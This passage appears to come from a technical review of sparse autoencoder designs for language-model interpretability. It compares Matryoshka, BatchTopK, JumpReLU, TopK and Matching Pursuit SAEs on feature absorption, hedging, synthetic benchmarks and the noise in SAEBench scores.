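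To prevent absorption, this penalty must be larger than what absorption saves. Let $\lambda$ be the squared error that the SAE could remove by using one active latent elsewhere. Absorption saves $0.05\lambda$ and adds a penalty of 0.05, so it helps only if $\lambda$ is more than 1. But representing $b$ removes an error of exactly 1, so in that case the SAE would do better to use B's latent elsewhere. The nested loss therefore always prevents absorption between two concepts of equal strength.

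It doesn't make the honest latent the best choice, however. Suppose we tilt the A latent a quarter of the way towards B, so that its decoder direction is $a + 0.25b$. On tokens with A alone, the prefix now has a small error of $0.25^2$. On tokens with both, the error falls from 1 to $0.75^2$. The average is

$$0.15 \times 0.0625 + 0.05 \times 0.5625 = 0.0375,$$

which beats the honest latent's 0.05. A quarter is the best possible tilt for this prefix because B is present in a quarter of A's cases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this fault: a dictionary with too few latents for its features mixes related features into the latents it has.

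The full dictionary can only partly correct the tilt, because the B latent can supply the missing $0.75b$ when B is present, but the unwanted $0.25b$ remains when B is absent.

| Dictionary | L0 | Error of the full dictionary | Error of the one-latent prefix | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Absorbing pair | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| A latent tilted by a quarter | 0.25 | 0.0094 | 0.0375 | 0.0469 |

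(A tilt of one seventh has the lowest sum, about 0.0429.) The table shows two reasons a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs worse. Its latents for A and B use more of the L0 budget than an absorbing pair would, which leaves less for other concepts. The tilt also leaves an error that the later latents can't remove.

*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024), one of two independent posts that introduced the method, had already made the argument about L0. It concluded that any method that fixes absorption will probably look worse on a plot of explained variance against L0. If so, some of Matryoshka's deficit on the frontier comes from how the frontier measures quality.

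### What the nested loss changed in practice

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in three settings of increasing realism. The simplest was an artificial dataset in which the features form a tree and each child appears only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, one for every feature. The ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing, and its decoder directions closely matched the true features.

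The next experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent often did not fire on Lily and Sue, which now had their own latents. This would matter for a test like SCR, because deleting the general latent would leave the gender information in the name latents.

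Nabeshima then compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs with 25,000 latents on the same model. One latent in the Matryoshka SAE had a 0.98 activation correlation with the original female-words latent. The nearest match in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". Nabeshima chose this example by hand, but also matched every latent in the small SAEs to its closest counterpart in the large ones. The matches were better on average in the Matryoshka SAEs at most places in the model, with exceptions in the first layer. However, the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed only about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size.

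In their largest test, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs are the natural comparison because they used the same activation rule and differed only in their loss.

| Measure, at an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
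| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%, while absorption fell by nine tenths. At larger values of L0, the language model also predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction, so the variance that the Matryoshka SAEs didn't reproduce may have mattered little to the model. The absorption rate and the number of latents per letter both come from the first-letter task, so they cover only one kind of concept.

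To measure composition, the researchers trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents are combinations of the same few concepts, the smaller SAE should reconstruct their directions well. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE and 42% in those of the Matryoshka SAE, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents share less information.

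Results for k-sparse probing and automated interpretability were less dramatic. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the other original post, described its results on both as mixed. The later paper reports better probing than BatchTopK at every sparsity, but about the same automated interpretability. The similar interpretability fits the mechanism, since a latent for one particular word can be easy to describe even if it has absorbed a general concept.

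The best evidence that the nested loss causes both effects comes from experiments that vary its strength. Bussmann and colleagues trained several versions with 65,536 latents on 200 million tokens:

- Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss brought the language model's loss close to BatchTopK's, but made absorption and SCR worse.
- Using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved loss recovered and again made absorption and SCR worse.
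- Using ten slightly improved absorption but made loss recovered and automated interpretability significantly worse.

Each time, either reconstruction or absorption improved while the other got worse, as the A/B example predicts. A fourth version stopped the larger dictionaries from influencing how the smaller ones trained. It had less absorption at low L0 but did worse on loss recovered, probing and SCR.

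Matryoshka SAEs showed no benefit in one experiment, on a small model trained only on chess games, where researchers know which facts about the board a latent should represent. They matched other designs up to an L0 of about 150 and did slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a lot. That could explain the results at high L0, but not the lack of advantage at low L0. Perhaps something other than absorption limited the scores on chess.

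Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50% longer, so Matryoshka would do somewhat less well in a comparison at equal compute than in these comparisons at equal data.

### Does it replace one fault with another?

The case for Matryoshka SAEs depends on small dictionaries learning general concepts cleanly. In a comment on *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Chanin objected that they don't, because hedging affects narrow SAEs and a Matryoshka SAE contains narrow SAEs by design.

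In Nabeshima's toy experiment, the parents' latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, which Nabeshima listed as an unsolved puzzle. Hedging would explain this, because if a parent latent's encoder direction is also tilted towards the child feature, its activation rises when the child appears.

*Feature Hedging* develops the objection, starting with an SAE that has one latent to represent two features, a parent and a child. The child was present in 20% of the parent's cases. The trained latent pointed mostly at the parent, with a component along the child about a quarter as large. (The calculation above would predict a fifth, but it fixes the activation at 1, while a real latent's activation can vary.) A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because this mixed latent fires no more often than one that points only at the parent.

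This can also happen when two features don't form a hierarchy. When the features were positively correlated, a single latent mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was high. When they were negatively correlated, the latent learned the first feature minus some of the second, and raising the penalty didn't change this. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the features correctly.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
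|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | Parent and child | Any correlated features |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Fails to fire on some cases | Points partly towards another feature |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. They measured how far the old directions changed along the new ones, compared with random directions. As a control, they trained a copy without the extra latents for the same time. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still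 present at 65,536 latents.

The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

This trade may still be worthwhile. In the A/B example, the tilted latent fires on every token that contains A, so a probe that reads it can still be perfect, while a probe that reads the absorbing latent can reach at most 87.5%. Hedging does more harm when someone deletes or changes the latent, because doing so also shifts the activation vector along $b$. It can also harm detection if B sometimes occurs without A, since B may then activate the A latent. Some tilt is arguably reasonable, though. If A nearly always occurs with one of a few special cases, a direction through the middle of them describes the model's actual activations, even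 if it isn't the pure direction for A.

Chanin and colleagues also propose adjusting the weight on the smaller dictionaries' errors to balance absorption against hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder direction and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right weight could make the two cancel. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left some hedging towards the most common child and some absorption by the rarest.

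On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with five nested dictionaries and gave each dictionary's error 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's. Averaged over ten training runs, these SAEs did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, probing and feature splitting, and absorption stayed low. SCR, however, improved with heavier weights on the small dictionaries. The researchers had expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing, and they don't fully understand this result. Bussmann and colleagues' weighting experiment also made SCR worse, so the two papers' SCR results are consistent, but they don't show which weighting is best overall.

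Another objection is that the nested loss prevents absorption only if the SAE learns the general concept in a smaller dictionary than the special case. In a comment on Nabeshima's post, Chanin gave the example of a general concept that occurs on 30% of tokens with strength 2 and a special case that occurs on 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the general concept adds $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ to the squared error, while leaving out the special case adds $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. A small dictionary would therefore reduce the error more by learning the special case first, and could then merge the general concept into it.

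Absorption can also survive between latents that enter at the same level. With fixed dictionary sizes, the first 2,048 latents always appear together, so the loss never measures how well some of them reconstruct without the rest. Nabeshima drew ten dictionary sizes at random for each batch, which can separate any two latents, but noted that this rarely separates neighbours. Bussmann and colleagues found that random sizes performed similarly to fixed sizes on most scores and slightly worse on SCR and probing.

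Dead latents are a further problem for very sparse Matryoshka SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) attribute a drop in Matryoshka's scores at low L0 on synthetic data to dead latents rather than to a fundamental fault in the design. They gave each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

The nested loss also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same latents each time it is trained. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make the latents more consistent by repeatedly retraining a Matryoshka SAE and carrying over the encoder directions that contributed most to the language model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents were kept in both of the last two selections. SAEs trained around these 197 latents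 improved on several SAEBench scores.

### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues justify the suite's JumpReLU activation rule partly by its slightly better frontier, but the developers used Matryoshka loss even though earlier work had found that it makes reconstruction worse.

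Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws. The technical paper doesn't test this claim. It evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire and how well a language model can describe them. It doesn't measure absorption or compare the SAEs with ones trained without the nested loss. It lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting among the open problems that other researchers might use the suite to study.

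## Can an autoencoder reconstruct better by learning worse features?

A Matryoshka SAE gives up some reconstruction to keep its general latents intact. An SAE can also make the opposite trade, improving its frontier while its latents get worse. When it may use only a few latents per token, it can lower its error by blending several features into each latent. Searching harder for a combination of latents that fits can also lower the error, by activating latents for features that are absent. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the true features, but experiments on language models suggest the same.

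### Too few active latents

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have orthogonal directions of length 1. Each occurs alone on 20% of tokens, both occur on another 20%, and neither occurs on the remaining 40%. An SAE has one latent for each feature but can activate only one latent per token. We can compare the correct dictionary with one whose first latent points along $a + 0.5b$ instead of $a$.

| Dictionary | Squared error, $a$ alone | Squared error, $b$ alone | Squared error, both | Average over all tokens |
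|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| First latent tilted towards $b$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The tilt adds a small error when $a$ occurs alone and removes a much larger one when both features occur, so the wrong dictionary has less than half the error of the correct one. If the SAE could use two latents on the tokens that need them, the correct dictionary would have no error, so tilting a latent would not help.

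Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested whether training produces such dictionaries. They generated data from five orthogonal features, each present in 40% of samples, so samples contained two features on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that the SAE would move away from it only if doing so lowered the loss. The latents for the other four features still each picked up a positive component of the shared feature. With negative correlations, they picked up a negative component instead. This is a form of hedging, but it came from having too few active latents, since the SAE had a latent for every feature.

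Negative correlations could do more damage in a language model, because most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger experiment had 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 active per sample. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

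The researchers also built an SAE directly from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although their latents bore little resemblance to those features.

On a frontier plot of these SAEs, the correct dictionary would rank below the trained one at every L0 under 11. Researchers who compare designs this way usually treat L0 as a free choice, so they consider whichever design reconstructs better at an L0 of 5 to be the better design at that sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that a training method able to find the true features would lose this comparison, and the field would discard it.

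This objection applies only when L0 is too low, since training recovered the correct dictionary at an L0 of 11. It also compares a trained SAE with an ideal one that nobody knows how to train on a language model. It shows that the loss can favour wrong features, but not which of two existing designs has better features.

### The right L0 for a language model

To apply the argument to a language model, we need to know which values of L0 are too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate this without knowing the features. If each latent's decoder direction represents a single feature, most directions should have a dot product near zero with a typical activation vector, because most features are absent from it. If the directions contain parts of many features, the dot products will be larger.

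They therefore calculate the dot product of every decoder direction with every activation vector in a batch, and sort all the results from largest to smallest. For a batch of $b$ vectors, they report the value at position $n \cdot b$:

$$s_n = z_{\downarrow}[n \cdot b].$$

Here $z_{\downarrow}$ is the sorted list, and $n$ is typically about half the number of latents, well above any plausible L0. The value therefore comes from latents that should be inactive, and a lower value suggests less mixing. On the 50-feature data, it was lowest at the correct L0, 11.

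The language-model experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $s_n$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks peaked at an L0 near 200. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a high $s_n$ and poor probing performance at low L0. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because it can set a separate threshold for each latent.

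An L0 of 200 is higher than most researchers use. Many public SAEs, even those for large models, have an L0 below 100. If this estimate is right, almost all of the 20 to 200 range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing designs is too low. The frontier also separates designs most clearly below an L0 of 100, where mixing features improves reconstruction.

However, the evidence for 200 is indirect. Probing may work best at that L0 even if the true number of active features is different. Several other SAEBench scores peak at quite different values. The estimate is also less clear on Gemma than on the artificial data. On layer 5, $s_n$ is nearly flat above 200 and has its minimum somewhere in that flat region.

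There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, most dot products were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had become very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its pre-activations at once. A latent can therefore look active only because its direction overlaps with that of another latent that really is active. Matching Pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing, avoids this by choosing latents one at a time. It starts with the whole activation vector as the residual, $r_0 = x$. At each step it picks the latent whose direction fits the residual best and subtracts that latent's contribution:

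$$i_t = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{i_t}.$$

The directions $d_i$ have length 1, and the encoder needs no weights of its own because it uses the decoder's directions.

We can try this on the example we used earlier to compare activation rules, where the vector is $x = (2, 1, 0.2)$, latents A, B and C point along the three axes, and D points along $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$.

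1. A has the largest dot product, 2.0. Subtracting its contribution leaves $(0, 1, 0.2)$.
2. B now fits best, with 1.0. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 0, 0.2)$.
3. C supplies the remaining 0.2, and the reconstruction is perfect.

TopK with $k = 3$ would choose A, B and D because D's pre-activation of 0.4 is larger than C's 0.2, and the resulting squared error would be 0.20. Matching Pursuit avoids this mistake because D's dot product with the residual falls to −0.8 once A's contribution is subtracted.

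In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around this algorithm. They hoped it would handle hierarchies well, since subtracting a general concept leaves the special case in the residual. On four vision models, the SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity.

Matching Pursuit also seemed to learn better features. On artificial data with 20 features in a two-level hierarchy, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it, but their latents for sibling concepts picked up negative components of each other. Matching Pursuit recovered the features perfectly when siblings were uncorrelated and still did well when they were mildly correlated. The researchers note that they did not aim to propose a superior design, and that a method that always takes the best next step can miss the best overall combination.

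The advantage in features did not carry over to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite 2025 experiments that compared Matching Pursuit with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had about 32,000 latents and trained on 300 million tokens, and the comparisons used L0s of about 85 and 265.

At both sparsities, Matching Pursuit explained the most variance and Matryoshka the least. But every Matching Pursuit SAE did notably worse than the other two designs on the sae-probes tasks, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. The designs that reconstructed better also had more absorption. Matryoshka had the least, and Matching Pursuit had much more than the other two, although its inventors had expected it to prevent absorption.

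These experiments covered one layer of one model, with few SAEs of each design. They didn't include SCR or TPP, which were too slow to run with this encoder. Each of the encoder's steps takes as much computation as a complete pass through an ordinary encoder, and some of the SAEs took about 24 hours to train on one GPU, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE.

A better search for latents can explain the gain in reconstruction, since a similar search nearly closed the gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs in the Gated paper. But it doesn't explain why probing and absorption got worse. The 20-feature experiment is little help here because its features fit into 20 dimensions with little or no overlap, while superposition makes a language model's features overlap.

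### SynthSAEBench: thousands of known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to test SAEs on artificial data closer in scale to a language model. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. An activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are active in each sample. The most common features are active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%.

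The data include two kinds of structure that are known to cause trouble for SAEs:

- **Hierarchy.** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, with three levels of children below each root and four children per parent. A child can be active only if its parent is, and never together with a sibling.
- **Correlation.** Random correlations make some features more or less likely to occur together, in addition to the effect of the hierarchy.

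The features also overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have too few. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

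The benchmark has two main measures of ground-truth recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the result over the $L$ latents:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot f_i| ,$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $f_i$ the true direction, both of length 1. F1 instead measures whether a latent is active at the right times. With precision $P$ as the share of the latent's activations where its best-matching feature is present, and recall $R$ as the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active,

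$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A latent that fires on 100 samples, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 120 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were similar to each other on all three measures. The two extremes match the results on Gemma-2-2B, which measured performance on a probing task, whereas MCC and F1 here measure the quality of the features themselves.

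The general pattern held when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features, the variability of their strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. The one notable exception was that plain ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when the features varied greatly in strength, and the researchers don't know why.

Two of these experiments help explain how reconstruction can improve while features get worse. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 but raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, which had trouble with dead latents. *Sparse but Wrong* would predict this, since an SAE gains more from mixing features when they are correlated.

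The other experiment varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this lowered explained variance for most designs. For Matching Pursuit, it raised explained variance but lowered MCC and F1, probably because more overlap means more wrong latents that happen to fit the residual. An ordinary encoder is less likely to select latents this way because it selects them all from a single set of dot products. This would also explain why Matching Pursuit did well with 20 features that hardly overlapped and poorly on a language model.

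Even the best SAEs detected features less accurately than supervised probes. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. A linear classifier can therefore detect these features easily, so the SAEs' errors aren't due to missing information. Raising the SAEs' L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

The two measures of recovery don't always agree either. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs on the same data, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In most designs, F1 fell once L0 passed a certain point, but MCC stayed high. So the decoder directions can remain accurate while the latents fire too often.

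An average sample in the benchmark contains 34 active features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for most of their follow-up experiments because it suited most SAE designs. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't have a separate latent for each of the benchmark's 16,384 features, so its best L0 should be lower than the number of active features. If the same is true of language models, the correct L0 depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model.

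### A synthetic study with a different winner

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also trained SAEs on data with known features, but Matryoshka did badly. The data had 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data.

In one version, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a latent in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

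In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered between 7% and 9%. The features those three recovered were almost all very common.

The uneven frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still explain most of the variance. We calculate from the distribution the researchers used that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. An SAE that learns only those features can reconstruct a good part of every vector and approximate some of the rest with latents that happen to fit. Learning the thousands of rare features adds little to explained variance.

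The study differs from *SynthSAEBench* in several ways that could affect which design wins.

| | *SynthSAEBench* | *Sanity Checks*, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Hierarchy and correlation | Yes | No |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Latents per feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Features active per sample | 34 | 20 |
| Similarity to the closest other feature | About 0.15 | About 0.36 |

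(The last figure is a calculation for random directions, not one the researchers report.)

Hierarchy is the obvious explanation. When features are independent, there are no general concepts to absorb, so Matryoshka's objective would increase hedging without the benefit of reducing absorption.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, which does have a hierarchy. Recovery in the table is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

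| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At $k = 20$, the four designs rank in the same order on reconstruction and recovery. At $k = 100$, the two rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied on both measures. On this evidence, the frontier predicts recovery well, and Matryoshka is worst on both measures. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka to be the best of their designs on the same data, in a comparison that included BatchTopK and JumpReLU but not TopK.

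The width of the SAEs may account for the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the designs and settings of their first study, where there was one latent per feature, but don't give the width they used here. Their formula for recovery finds the closest latent for each true feature. If the average covers all 16,384 features, an SAE with 4,096 latents could score only about 0.5 at best, since each latent would have to stand in for about four nearly orthogonal features. TopK's 0.825 would then require a much wider SAE. With enough latents for every feature, the ordinary designs would have less reason to hedge, while Matryoshka's inner dictionaries would still be too narrow. (If the average covers latents instead, this argument fails.)

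Training settings could matter too. TopK explained much more variance than BatchTopK here, but Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2 and Gemma, so BatchTopK may have trained poorly in this comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for artificial data and improved Matryoshka's results by modifying its loss for dead latents. Training both groups' SAEs at both widths with the same code would show which of these explanations is right.

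Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also consider its lead an artifact of their simplified data, because when they compared it with SAEs whose weights were partly frozen at random values on a real language model, TopK had no similar advantage. But TopK's lead persisted on *SynthSAEBench*, so simplified data can't be the only cause.

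Both studies show that an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering most of the features. But only *SynthSAEBench* shows a design, Matching Pursuit, with better reconstruction and worse features. In *Sanity Checks*, the designs that missed the features reconstructed no better than TopK. They may have missed them because training didn't find a good dictionary, not because a bad one reconstructed better.

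### Do gains on artificial data carry over?

Artificial data contains only the structure its designers put in. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their benchmark assumes every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model, and that it simplifies hierarchy and correlations. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can check whether the benchmark's settings are realistic. The conflict over Matryoshka shows how much such choices can matter.

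The researchers describe the benchmark as a minimum test. It gives SAEs the kind of data they were designed for, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Poor scores are therefore more informative than good ones. But even a poor score could mislead if the artificial features overlap much more than real ones do, because that would penalise Matching Pursuit unfairly.

The benchmark reproduces several results from language models, including the good latents of Matryoshka SAEs, the poor latents of Matching Pursuit SAEs and the advantage of supervised probes. This supports the benchmark, but these results were already known when the researchers designed it. A stronger test would be whether a new design that does well on the benchmark also improves SAEs for language models.

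One of the benchmark's developers tried this in 2026 with an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent repeatedly proposed a change to the SAE, wrote the code, trained the SAE and reported the result, while the developer occasionally edited its list of ideas. Starting from a Matryoshka SAE, the agent raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A decoder with 4,096 latents reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when trained with the true feature activations, so 0.84 is close to the limit for this width.

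The final design combined several changes:

- Training started with a higher $k$ and lowered it gradually.
- The smaller nested dictionaries received training signals from the full dictionary but not from the intermediate ones.
- The SAE sorted its latents by how often they fired before dividing them into nested dictionaries.
- The loss gave slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructed badly.
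- The encoder made a second pass. It computed the residual left by its first attempt, encoded that, and added 0.3 times the result to the pre-activations before choosing the active latents again.

The agent adapted the second pass from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that the developer had never heard of. The pass makes the design slightly more like Matching Pursuit. One correction worked best. In later tests, using more than three raised explained variance but made the latents match the true features less well. This is the same tradeoff as with Matching Pursuit, but within a single design.

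Another researcher's group of Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After encoding a sample, the method checks whether removing each active latent would harm the reconstruction, and switches off those that contribute too little. That score is higher than the supervised probes' 0.974, so the probes were not an upper limit.

There is no clear evidence yet that these gains carry over to language models. With the setting that worked on artificial data, the second encoder pass seemed to break SAEs trained on a language model. The developer couldn't distinguish the effect of a weaker correction from noise. Scores on SAEBench often moved in opposite directions, with TPP rising while SCR fell. Testing a single change properly would take many training runs and could cost more than $1,000 in computing. The developer still expects some of the changes, especially sorting latents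 by frequency, to help.

The agent may also have overfitted its design to the benchmark. It tried many ideas on one artificial dataset and kept those that raised the score, so some of the gains could be chance or depend on that dataset's settings. The developer plans to use a set of artificial datasets with different properties, which would make such overfitting less likely.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) instructs agents to start from SAEBench and look for a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier on real language-model activations. An improvement must hold on new data and in two families of language models, preserve the models' behaviour, and use more than a small, fixed set of latents. These conditions rule out some empty improvements, but not the kind that Matching Pursuit made on Gemma-2-2B, where reconstruction improved but the latents became worse at detecting concepts.

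## Are the downstream scores reliable enough to overrule the frontier?

Some downstream scores are reliable enough, but SCR and TPP, which provided much of SAEBench's evidence against the frontier, have serious problems. When a downstream score and the frontier rank two SAEs differently, the downstream score may be wrong, either because it varies from run to run or because it consistently measures something other than usefulness.

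In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench scores: the original probing tasks, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. He co-authored SAEBench and helped implement its absorption test. The audit leaves out the absorption test because that test diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning test because it needs chat models.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran every test five times on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE and changed only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test. Automated interpretability, for example, samples 1,000 latents at random. Keeping the same 1,000 latents each time halved the standard deviation of its scores.

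Suppose a score has standard deviation $s$ across seeds. The difference between two single runs then has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

If two SAEs, each scored once, differ by less than the threshold in the table, the difference could easily be noise. Two of the thresholds, both at 20 latents, follow from the published standard deviations.

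| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | about 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | about 0.06 |
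| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is by far the noisiest metric relative to its score. With 20 latents, the setting SAEBench reported, another SAE would need to score more than twice as high as this one before the difference could be distinguished from noise. SCR is much less noisy. RAVEL's noise is low partly because it averages cause and isolation scores, which each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 but whose errors cancel. This is presumably because a mask that copies more latents changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs other attributes more often.

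By the same method, scoring each SAE three times lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$, and scoring it five times lowers it to about $1.5s$. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are lower than its own formula gives. The noise was similar on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, although standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two.

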